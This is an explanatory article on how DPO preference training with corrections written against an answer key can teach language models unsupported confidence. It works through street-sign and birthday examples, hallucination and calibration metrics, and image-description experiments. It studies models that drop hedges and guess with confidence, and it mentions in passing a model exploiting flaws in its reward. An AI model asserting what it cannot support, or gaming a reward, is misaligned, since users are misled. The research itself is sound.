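# Preference training on corrections written with the answer key: does it teach unsupported confidence?

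## How the pairs are built and what counts as unsupported confidence

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Developers often get the better response from a stronger model, the corrector, which compares a weaker model's answer with a known correct answer, the answer key, and fixes what is wrong. The weaker model, called the policy, never sees the answer key.

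*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the birthday of an invented person, Mia Holdner, as 1 April in one of its example valid statements. Suppose someone asks a small model for this date and it answers, "I'm not sure, but I think it is in August." A corrector who can see the answer key, which reads "1 April", changes this to "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April." The rewrite is true and more useful than the original. But it drops the words "I'm not sure" and gives a date that was not in the small model's training text or the question and could not be inferred from either.

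Real models do get questions of this kind. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### From a sampled answer to a training pair

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, set out the whole procedure for models that describe images. They first sample a response from the model they are about to train, with enough randomness to bring out its characteristic errors. They then give GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, the picture, the prompt, the sampled response and a reference response, which the instructions call an "approximate ideal answer". GPT-4V scores each sentence from 1 to 4, names the type of error and rewrites faulty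 sentences with as few changes as possible, adding a sentence only if something essential is missing. The rewritten text becomes the chosen response and the original sample becomes the rejected one. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

In one of their examples, the small model mentions a potted plant in a living room, and GPT-4V changes it to a vase with flowers on the mantel. The policy receives the same photograph, so it can see this fact, unlike the birthday, if its vision is good enough. GPT-4V also makes mistakes, and Yang and colleagues mark several in its feedback on that picture.

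Keeping the changes small concentrates the training signal on them. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to check the facts in long texts, takes this furthest. It uses the model's original run as the rejected response, changes only the corrected decisions in the chosen one, and masks every unchanged position out of the comparison. Masking the Holdner pair the same way would leave the policy two differences to learn from, the date and the missing doubt.

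A developer can also use the answer key to grade responses that the policy wrote itself, rather than to write the chosen response. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct text from a language model's internal activations. It samples eight candidates for each input, scores them, and pairs the best with the worst if their scores differ by more than 0.2. Because the policy writes every word, the chosen response can't contain facts copied from the key. Grading can still reward a lucky guess, since eight random guesses at a birthday will include the right one about 2% of the time.

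A third use is to label existing responses. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, started from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini mark each response as factual or hallucinated. Where the preferred response was hallucinated and the other was factual, they swapped the two. Their labels come from a model's judgement rather than a true answer key, but the principle is the same. Labelling doesn't change the wording of the chosen response, but the policy didn't write that response, so its contents may still be unfamiliar to the policy.

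### The DPO loss

The usual training method for such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on human preferences and then optimized the policy against it. DPO does the work of both steps with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

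Here $x$ is the prompt, including any image or document that comes with it, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $D$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much training has changed the probability of response $y$, and the loss falls as $\rho(y_w)$ rises relative to $\rho(y_l)$.

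The answer key does not appear in this formula. The corrector used it to write $y_w$, but the policy must assign $y_w$ a probability from $x$ alone, so at best it can learn to spread probability over the rewrites a corrector might have produced.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference policy. To reach a 90% preference for the chosen response under the loss, training must raise the odds of chosen against rejected to $9^{1/\beta}$ times the reference policy's odds. That factor is 9 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 3.5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1, the value that Yang and colleagues use. Over a response of a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), the larger factor is only about 1.25 per token. Still, a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference policy before the training pressure eases.

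Plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response uses a simpler loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, with no rejected response or reference policy. Training on it keeps raising the probability of the chosen response toward 1. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so a policy can lower it by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Yang and colleagues saw the probability of chosen responses drop in this way and added a term to the loss to prevent it. For the Holdner pair, fine-tuning would teach the sentence with the date. DPO would also push the policy away from "I'm not sure", and could do so while hardly teaching the date.

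It also matters who wrote the text. Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure samples both responses from the reference policy. Such text is on-policy, meaning that the policy would readily produce it, while text it would hardly ever produce is off-policy. Yang and colleagues count a response as on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it a probability above a small threshold $\epsilon$. Corrections by a stronger model often fall below this threshold, and then, they argue, DPO can scarcely learn from them. After the first update, the pair already counts as correctly ordered under the loss, so its weight drops towards zero while the rewrite is still far too improbable for the policy ever to generate. They therefore run supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites and the reference answers before DPO. This makes the rewrites on-policy but doesn't give the policy grounds for them, just as DeepSeek-V3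 had no grounds for "3 July" even though that answer was on-policy.

### Support in the input and support in the weights

An assertion is supported if the policy could justify it from its input or from knowledge in its weights. Unsupported confidence means stating something as settled when the policy's own information leaves it uncertain, whether or not the statement is true. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly distinguishes text-grounded requests, such as summarizing a supplied article, from knowledge-seeking ones, such as asking what causes flu.

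Support in the input is usually easier to check than support in stored knowledge, because a person can read the document or look at the image. Activations are an exception because they are long lists of numbers, and a person can't tell by looking at them which descriptions they justify. There is no list of what a model has stored, but repeated sampling gives a rough indication. If the model gives three different dates for someone's birthday in three attempts, that is fair evidence that it has not stored the date.

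The word "hallucination" overlaps with unsupported confidence, but how much depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood, and they note that it is also commonly used for text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The Holdner rewrite is true, so it is not a hallucination in the first sense, but it would be one in the second sense if the small model had produced it before training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the context or instructions that the user supplied.

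### What can go wrong, and which measurements show it

A policy that has learned from many pairs like Holdner's may state a false date for the next person. It may also state a true one by luck, and a listener who checks the answer will then trust the model more than it deserves. And it may stop expressing doubt in cases where it once would have hedged ("I think", "probably") or abstained, meaning declined to answer for lack of knowledge.

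Different measurements detect each of these. Suppose a policy is tested on 100 questions. Before training, it answers 40 correctly and abstains on the rest. After training, it answers all 100 with full confidence, getting the same 40 right and guessing correctly on 6 of the other 60.

| Measurement | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 40% | 46% |
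| Hallucination rate | incorrect answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 0% | 100% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 60% | 0% |
| Calibration error | gap between confidence and accuracy, on answered questions | 0 | 0.54 |

Guessing raises accuracy because lucky guesses count as correct and wrong ones carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$.

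The hallucination rate in the table follows Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. In their tests, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (on its high setting) each answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, Grok 4 gave false answers to about 39 of every 100 questions and GPT-5 to about 49. Among current models, the most accurate are still not always the best at abstaining. On the updated leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%), but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest (8%).

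A model may have a low hallucination rate only because it often declines to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore asks for abstention rates alongside accuracy, since a model that is 85% accurate and abstains on 5% of questions behaves differently from one that is 85% accurate and abstains on 40%. *I-CALM* (2026) also asks for a best guess after every abstention, to see whether the model was declining questions it would have got wrong. Neither approach detects when a model stops hedging an answer it still gives. Jackson and colleagues count a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer, so the small model's doubtful "August" would most likely score as an ordinary error, and training could remove the doubt without changing the abstention rate.

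A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. To calculate the expected calibration error, evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. This measurement exposes lucky guessing only across many answers, since a single lucky answer looks the same as one the model knew. *CalibraRL* (2026) computes the error on answered questions only, so it should be read alongside the abstention rate. The error also depends on where the confidence figure comes from. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities, which users don't automatically see. A model could have well-calibrated internal probabilities and still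 write every sentence in the same confident tone.

### Two expectations

Does training on such rewrites teach the policy to be right, or to sound as if it knew?

The optimistic argument starts from the fact that a policy often contains knowledge it doesn't use. In a talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that when an answer is already in the network, fine-tuning on it teaches no new fact but does teach the model to answer correctly. Unlike demonstrations, preference pairs also include a rejected response containing the policy's own mistake. Goldberg considers this kind of negative feedback much more powerful than correct examples alone.

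Schulman and Goldberg are also the main sources of the opposite expectation. Schulman's example is a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. He argued that if "Solo" is not in the network's knowledge, training on the correct answer teaches the network to make answers up, and he predicted the same for small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Goldberg grants that the policy might only memorize that one answer, which does no harm, but if it generalizes, it learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* extends this to any imitator of a better-informed demonstrator, which in effect guesses the missing facts and then acts as confidently as if it had observed them.

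In the comments on Goldberg's essay, some readers objected that training all of a network's weights also updates its knowledge, so an answer is no longer unknown to the model once it has learned it. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models after supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base models and models trained further with human feedback. A different reader replied that the advantage over the models trained with human feedback was small and appeared only at the largest model size.

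Pairs written with the answer key fall between the two cases that Goldberg compares. The rejected response is the policy's own, as in reinforcement learning, and the chosen one is someone else's, as in supervised training. The effect on confidence may then depend largely on how often the rejected responses hedge. If they are mostly confident errors, both responses in a pair are equally confident and differ in their facts. If many of them hedge, the policy is repeatedly trained to prefer a confident response to a hedged one. Under both expectations, the policy could improve on facts that it can see or already knows. They differ on facts like Mia Holdner's birthday, where a policy that had learned to be right would still say it was not sure.

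## A worked example: a street sign the model cannot read

An invented example shows what training teaches the policy about a fact it can't see. A photograph contains a street sign that is too blurred for the policy to read. Given the rest of the picture, the name is equally likely to be Ash, Birch, Cedar or Dale Street, and the corrector knows which it is. The policy outputs either one of these names or "illegible". Before training, it outputs "illegible" on 60% of such photographs, "Ash Street" on 16%, and each of the other names on 8%. A quarter of the names it gives are right, so it names the street correctly on 10% of the photographs and wrongly on 30%.

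Assume unlimited training data, including endless photographs that the policy cannot tell apart but that show different streets. Assume also that the policy can take any distribution over its five possible answers, and that training continues until the loss can fall no further. Let $p(A)$ be the probability that the sign reads Ash Street given everything the policy can see, which is 0.25 here, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ be the probability that the policy answers Ash Street before training, which is 0.16.

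### A corrector that always writes the true name

Suppose the corrector replaces every wrong name and every "illegible" with the true name, and leaves right names alone. Supervised fine-tuning on all the resulting answers, including those that needed no correction, trains the model to give each answer as often as it appears in them. Each name makes up a quarter of the answers and "illegible" never appears, so the model learns to give each name 25% of the time and never say "illegible". It is now right on 25% of the photographs, up from 10%, and wrong on 75%, up from 30%.

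DPO needs pairs, and a right name provides none because there is nothing to correct. A pair with B chosen and A rejected arises when the sign says Birch and the policy wrote "Ash". The policy's answer depends only on what it sees, so this happens with probability $p(B)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$. The reverse pair has probability $p(A)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)$. For any two answers, the average DPO loss is lowest when the preference that the policy implies, $\sigma(\beta[\log\rho(B)-\log\rho(A)])$, equals the share of their comparisons that B wins. Therefore

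$$\beta\log\frac{\rho(B)}{\rho(A)}=\log\frac{p(B)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p(A)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

Since $\rho$ is the ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, solving for the trained policy gives

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right)^{1-1/\beta}\left(\frac{p(B)}{p(A)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This equation can hold for every pair of the four names at once. This follows from a more general result, which *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses as its starting point. Given enough data to cover every response, preference training fits the policy's implied scores to the distribution behind the preferences. Here that distribution is proportional to $p(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, or how often the corrector writes a name relative to how often the policy does.

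When $\beta$ is 1, the first factor disappears and each name ends up at its true probability, 25%, just as with fine-tuning. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, DPO overshoots. The policy originally produced "Ash" twice as often as "Birch", so "Ash" appeared too often among the rejected answers. Under the formula, "Birch" becomes $2^9$, or 512, times as likely as "Ash". "Ash Street" falls to 0.07% and the other three names rise to about 33% each, although all four are equally well supported.

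The overshoot can also go in the other direction. If the policy started with all four names equally common, but the picture made Ash twice as likely as each of the others, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would turn that 2-to-1 advantage into 1,024 to 1. The policy would then say "Ash Street" 99.7% of the time and be right 40% of the time. $\beta$ would cancel out, and the proportions would stay the same, only if the policy's starting proportions already matched the evidence.

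DPO still trains the hedge away, because "illegible" is the rejected answer in two thirds of all the pairs and the chosen answer in none. The loss therefore keeps falling as the hedge's probability approaches zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that this holds for any response that always loses, whatever the value of $\beta$. DPO's pull towards the reference policy weakens as preferences become more one-sided, and vanishes when one response wins every time. Raising $\beta$ would only make training take longer to remove the hedge.

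Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, replaces DPO's unlimited reward for one-sided preferences with a bounded one. When one of two responses always wins, IPO moves the log-odds between them by $1/(2\beta)$ and then stops. At $\beta=0.1$ that cuts the hedge's odds by a factor of about 148, so a hedge that began at 60% would end near 1%. IPO doesn't eliminate the hedge, but like DPO it trains the model to hedge less.

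Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses before they run DPO, as Yang and colleagues do. In this example, fine-tuning alone would give each name 25%, but if the rejected answers still came from the original policy, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would then make "Ash" 1,024 times rarer than "Birch". Repeating the whole procedure does not help either. A second round that sampled from the overshooting policy and used it as the reference would turn odds of 512 to 1 in favour of "Birch" into odds of $2^{81}$ to 1 in favour of "Ash". In this example, repeated rounds converge only if $\beta$ is above one half.

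Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that related training loops can fail in a similar way. They study IPO when each round's policy supplies the samples and reference for the next. With aggressive updates and mostly on-policy samples, the policy can oscillate if the preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) or collapse onto a few responses if the preferences form a strong ranking. They find similar behaviour for DPO. Their preferences are fixed in advance, whereas here the policy's own errors determine which pairs exist, so the starting policy affects which responses win even in a single round.

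### A corrector that replaces wrong names with "illegible"

A cautious developer might instead tell the corrector to replace each wrong name with "illegible" and leave everything else alone. Right names then have no correction to be paired with, so they drop out of the preference data. In every remaining pair, "illegible" is preferred to a name.

DPO therefore drives the probability of every name towards zero, even on signs that the policy can nearly read. Suppose the policy reads a slightly blurred sign correctly nine times in ten. Only the one wrong answer in ten produces a pair, and that pair favours "illegible". The correct readings produce no pairs, so no pair favours the correct name. A policy that reads better produces fewer pairs and learns more slowly, but with unlimited training it still stops reading the sign altogether. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the general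 point that DPO has no explicit signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the comparisons.

Fine-tuning on the same corrected answers has a milder effect, because those answers include the correct names. On the sign that the policy reads nine times in ten, the trained policy would still name the street 90% of the time. On the fully blurred sign, it would say "illegible" 90% of the time and give a name the other 10%. Every name in that training set is correct because the corrector removed the wrong ones, but the trained policy is right only a quarter of the time when it gives a name, because it cannot tell for which photographs the corrector left the answer unchanged.

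### An answer key that decides between a name and "illegible"

Now suppose the developer pairs each name that the policy produces with "illegible", and uses the answer key only to decide which of the two wins. A right name beats "illegible", and a wrong one loses to it. A name with probability $p$ of being right wins a share $p$ of its comparisons, so at the optimum

$$\beta\log\frac{\rho(\text{name})}{\rho(\text{illegible})}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

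The right-hand side is the logit of $p$, so the odds of giving the name rather than saying "illegible" change by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. On the blurred sign, $p$ is 0.25. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds fall by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the policy gives a name on roughly one photograph in 90,000. If the sign were clearer and the policy could be right 60% of the time, the odds of naming would rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

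With a small $\beta$, the policy therefore behaves nearly like a threshold rule, answering when its answer is more likely right than wrong and hedging otherwise. The starting policy shifts the threshold slightly. A name that starts at 8% probability, against 60% for "illegible", becomes the more probable response once $p$ passes about 55%.

A developer can make the threshold stricter by giving more weight to the pairs with wrong names. Weighting each of them by $t/(1-t)$ moves the threshold from one half to $t$, so counting each one three times sets the threshold at 75% certainty. Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalty for wrong answers in tests.

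The table gives the results for the blurred sign under each kind of data.

| Training data | Method | "Ash" | Each other name | "Illegible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 16% | 8% | 60% |
| True name replaces errors and hedges | Fine-tuning, or DPO at β = 1 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| True name replaces errors and hedges | DPO at β = 0.1 | 0.07% | 33.3% | 0% |
| "Illegible" replaces wrong names | Fine-tuning | 4% | 2% | 90% |
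| "Illegible" replaces wrong names | DPO at any β | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Key decides between name and "illegible" | DPO at β = 1 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 81.8% |
| Key decides between name and "illegible" | DPO at β = 0.1 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

### Why the name averages out and the tone does not

A corrector who always writes the true name could teach the policy both which street a photograph shows and to always name a street. The true name depends on information the policy doesn't have. Across photographs that look the same to the policy, the corrector writes "Ash" on some and "Birch" on others, so the policy can learn only how often each name appears. But the corrector names a street on every photograph and never hedges, so the policy fully learns to do the same.

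Researchers working on robots and game-playing agents reached this result before anyone applied it to language models. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) study a student that imitates a teacher who can see more than it can. They prove that a student able to represent any policy available to it learns, in each situation, the average of what the teacher does across all the states that look the same to the student. They call the difference between this average and the teacher's behaviour the imitation gap.

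By the same averaging, a confident corrector should do no harm when the policy can read the sign. All the photographs that look the same to the policy then show the same name, so the average is that name, and a policy that had hedged unnecessarily learns to give it. A corrector can also teach hedging as thoroughly as naming, provided it hedges according to something the policy can see. If it writes "illegible" whenever the letters are less than ten pixels high, the policy can learn that rule.

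### Where real training departs from the example

Real training stops early, and that alone may preserve the hedge. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one of the usual ways to limit overfitting in DPO. How well it works depends on $\beta$. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each pair has a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. Once training has made "illegible" a thousand times rarer relative to the names, this weight is 0.001 if $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight is still 0.33, two thirds of its starting value, so the pair continues to affect training.

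Real data are also finite, and a given photograph may appear only once, with one true name. The loss is then the same as if that name were always right for that photograph. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that even a response which people prefer only 80% of the time can win every comparison in a small sample, and DPO then treats the preference as certain. A large network may memorize that this photograph goes with Birch Street. As Goldberg argued about memorized answers, this does no harm in itself, but it doesn't help the model with the next blurred sign.

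Training affects the model's answer on the next sign through the parameters that all the examples share. The updates for names such as "Ash" and "Birch" differ in direction between photographs and partly cancel, but the updates against "illegible" all have the same direction, so they are the most likely to spread to signs, and perhaps to questions about other things, that never appeared in training. Sharing parameters could also make the threshold that the answer key would otherwise teach less sharp. The policy has to distinguish the signs it can read from those it can't, and if it does that poorly, it may just hedge a little more or a little less everywhere.

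Finally, a language model can give far more than five answers, including "I can't make it out" and "possibly Birch Street". DPO acts directly only on the wordings that occur in the pairs, so some of the probability taken from one hedge could move to another that the policy never sampled. The example is best read as showing which way the loss pushes and where the policy would end up if nothing intervened, and its exponents of ten are not forecasts.

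### The safe door that the teacher never opens

A student that imitates a better-informed teacher may not only fail to copy it exactly but also miss the options that suit its own ignorance, because the teacher has no use for them. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which the student would have to find by trial and error. The others open freely. One of these gives a reward of 2, the rest give a penalty of 2, and the good door changes each time. A teacher who knows where it is goes straight to it. With four doors in all, a student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three free doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have learned the code and scored 1 every time.

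The coded door corresponds to saying "illegible", which is less rewarding than giving the right name but dependable, and which the teacher never does. Weihs and colleagues warn that later reinforcement learning may not repair the damage. It improves on what the student already tries, and a student that has learned to ignore the coded door may practically never enter the code by chance. In this game, starting reinforcement learning after imitation is strictly worse than starting it from scratch. A policy that no longer says "illegible" would be similarly difficult to correct, although a one-word answer is much easier to rediscover than a long code.

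They propose imitating selectively. During training, an auxiliary policy that sees only what the student sees tries to predict what the teacher will do. The student imitates the teacher where this prediction succeeds and learns from rewards where it fails. On a readable sign, the auxiliary policy would predict the corrector's answer almost perfectly. On the blurred sign, it could do no better than assign each name a 25% probability, so the student would learn from rewards instead. Across 13 tasks in grid worlds and 3D simulators, this method did better than imitation, reinforcement learning, or fixed combinations of the two.

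For a language model, how well the remedy works depends on the reward. A reward that gives "illegible" and a wrong street name the same score favours guessing, as Kalai and colleagues showed for tests.

### Acting as if one had read the sign

The averaging argument also underlies Leo Gao's claim, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that an imitator guesses the facts it lacks. Behaviour cloning is plain imitation of recorded demonstrations, equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. If a demonstrator's behaviour $x$ depends on a hidden fact $h$, then $P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)P(h)$, so sampling from $P(x)$ is the same as drawing $h$ from the prior $P(h)$ and then drawing $x$ from $P(x\mid h)$. The policy trained to name streets in effect picks one of four streets with equal probability, then writes the sentence that a person who had read the sign would write.

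Gao's own example is about asking questions rather than making assertions. People with more common sense than the model seldom need to ask about everyday matters, so a model that imitates them will ask just as seldom and fill in what it doesn't know. Nothing in the output distinguishes what it filled in from what it observed. The same problem can arise even when the model and its demonstrators have the same information. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will learn to use a calculator as rarely as they do.

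Conversely, a demonstrator who knows less than the model teaches it to be underconfident, for instance to look up things it already knows. If the corrector is a strong model with the answer key, it will nearly always know more than the policy about the point being corrected, so its corrections will probably teach the policy to be overconfident.

Gao does see reinforcement learning as a way to fix this, since an overconfident or underconfident model earns less reward than a calibrated one. The risk is that the model will exploit flaws in the reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this risk, but the usual penalty treats a change in calibration like any other change, so Gao suggests looking for one that penalizes corrections to confidence lightly and other changes heavily. DPO's implicit penalty has the opposite fault here, since it stops restraining the model when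 a hedged answer always loses.

A reader commenting on the post pointed to an earlier paper on what a model does after it has guessed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records omit what the expert was told. When the model chooses, it opens a box at random, which is correct given the information it has. It then predicts with certainty that it has found the prize, although the chance is really one half. The chosen box contained the prize in every record, and the model treats its own guess as if it were the expert's choice, and therefore as evidence of where the prize is.

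In the street sign example, this affects the sentences after the name. The corrector's answers may go on to give directions from Birch Street, or add that the sign is easy to read, but only when the sign really says Birch. A policy trained on these answers will write "Birch Street" when the name has a 25% chance of being right, then continue as if it were certain. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give a similar example of a language model that guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell, reads its own guess back as part of the text, and then commits to it more strongly.

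Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about how the world was before the model acted. After opening a box at random, the model should still think the prize equally likely to be in either. They demonstrate the difference with five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the others, and a model of an expert who usually plays the best machine. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in one run it played the same poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds. When it treated them as interventions, it explored and moved towards the best machine.

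Training a model to behave this way requires an expert who watches it act and shows at each step what they would have done next. Recordings of the expert alone aren't enough. Douglas and colleagues agree that adding more recordings doesn't help, but they prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results removes the delusion, and they demonstrate this with small models in simple games. Pairs built from the policy's own errors supply part of such feedback, because the rejected answer shows the policy a guess that failed, but the chosen answer still comes from someone who has read the sign.

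Correcting this delusion completely would still not restore the hedge. In the box problem, the corrected model still opens a box at random, because the expert always opens one, but it no longer assigns high probability to having chosen well. The corresponding street-sign policy would answer "Birch Street" and report 25% confidence if asked, which would be an improvement for a user who asks. Ortega and colleagues also expect the problem to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden fact, as they do when the policy can read the sign.

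### What privileged information is good for

A different line of research concerns how a learner can benefit from information that it will lack later. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces it to Vapnik and Vashist, who set out the theory of learning using privileged information in 2009. In their model, the extra information helps to identify which training examples are difficult, but the final decision is made without it. In the street sign example, the training procedure could use the answer key to flag the photograph as one on which names are often wrong, without revealing the name. Lopez-Paz and colleagues later showed that distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs, fits the same framework.

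In robotics, copying a better-informed teacher sometimes works very well. In *Learning by Cheating*, one driving agent learns with access to the exact layout of the road scene, and a second agent, which has only a camera, learns by imitating the first. In another system, RMA, the student learns to reconstruct the teacher's privileged information from its own recent history before acting on it. Robert and Qader conclude from such cases that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at test time, and harmful if the student must presuppose or memorize it. They consider this one of the settled results in their field, but most of the language model work they review is less than six months old and uses models of a few billion parameters at most.

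The harm may also be a matter of degree. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) find that privileged information can shift a model's behaviour far from what it would otherwise do, which makes the skill much harder to transfer to a model that lacks the information. They therefore train a single model as both teacher and student at the same time. Only the teacher sees the extra information, and it is penalized for outputs to which the student assigns low probability. On customer-service and travel-planning tasks, the resulting student beat models trained in the standard way on a stronger model's full reasoning.

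Such a penalty would be large for the true name on the blurred photograph of the street sign, where the student gives that name a probability of 8% or 16%, and small on a clear photograph. The teacher would still write "illegible" only if the reward made that worthwhile. By Robert and Qader's rule, a corrected name is a sound lesson if the student could read it by looking more closely at the same pixels, which is impossible on the blurred sign.

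## Image descriptions corrected against a reference answer

When a model describes images, the policy and the corrector usually look at the same picture. The policy could have seen some of the corrected details but not others, such as the name on the blurred street sign. Unlike in the street-sign example, a policy writing a description can also leave out an object it is unsure about. Most correction schemes both delete details and replace them. Deleting an invented dog teaches the policy to leave such things out, while replacing a wrong clock time with the right one teaches it to state the time.

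### GPT-4V corrects LLaVA

Yang and colleagues applied their method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images. They drew 4,800 examples at random from RLAIF-V, a public preference dataset, and used its preferred responses as the reference answers. This answer key is weak because in RLAIF-V a model writes both responses and a stronger model picks the one with fewer errors, so the preferred response may still contain some. Yang and colleagues allowed for this in their instructions to GPT-4V. They told it that the reference may be incomplete or incorrect, and asked it to treat the image as the main authority and to change a sentence only when certain that it is wrong.

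The mistakes that Yang and colleagues found in GPT-4V's feedback are not surprising. Yu, Yao and colleagues had people check GPT-4V's answers about images for *RLHF-V*, and 45.9% contained at least one hallucination. Some chosen responses are therefore probably false as well as unsupported, and the policy learns from them just as it does from the true ones.

Training then has the two stages described earlier, fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO stage also pairs a good response to the intact image with the same response to a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked, which pushes the policy to rely on the image.

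The main results come from two benchmarks, AMBER, which has 1,004 images with lists of the objects in them, and Object HalBench (Object-Hal), which has 300 test cases. Both measure how many descriptions mention an object that isn't in the image. AMBER also measures coverage, the share of the listed objects that a description mentions.

| Model | Training | False objects, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER | False objects, Object HalBench |
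|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| 7B | DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B | Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| 13B | None | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| 13B | Fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| 13B | DPO only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| 13B | Both | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

The two stages together cut faulty descriptions by at least three fifths on both benchmarks. They also lowered coverage, and Yang and colleagues say the trained models tend to avoid uncertain assertions. The tradeoff was steeper on a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, where descriptions with false objects fell from 73.3% to 25.0% and coverage fell from 72.9% to 61.2%. On these measures, training on corrections made with a reference answer taught the policy to say less and did not teach it to assert more than it could see.

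### Can DPO learn an improbable correction?

Yang and colleagues use KL divergence to explain why the fine-tuning stage helps. DPO's underlying objective penalizes a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. As the reference policy's probability for a response approaches zero, the divergence of any policy that gives that response a fixed positive probability goes to infinity. They conclude that DPO can never learn such a response.

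This is true in the limit, which a language model never reaches. Its final step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities greater than zero, so every response has some probability and the divergence stays finite.

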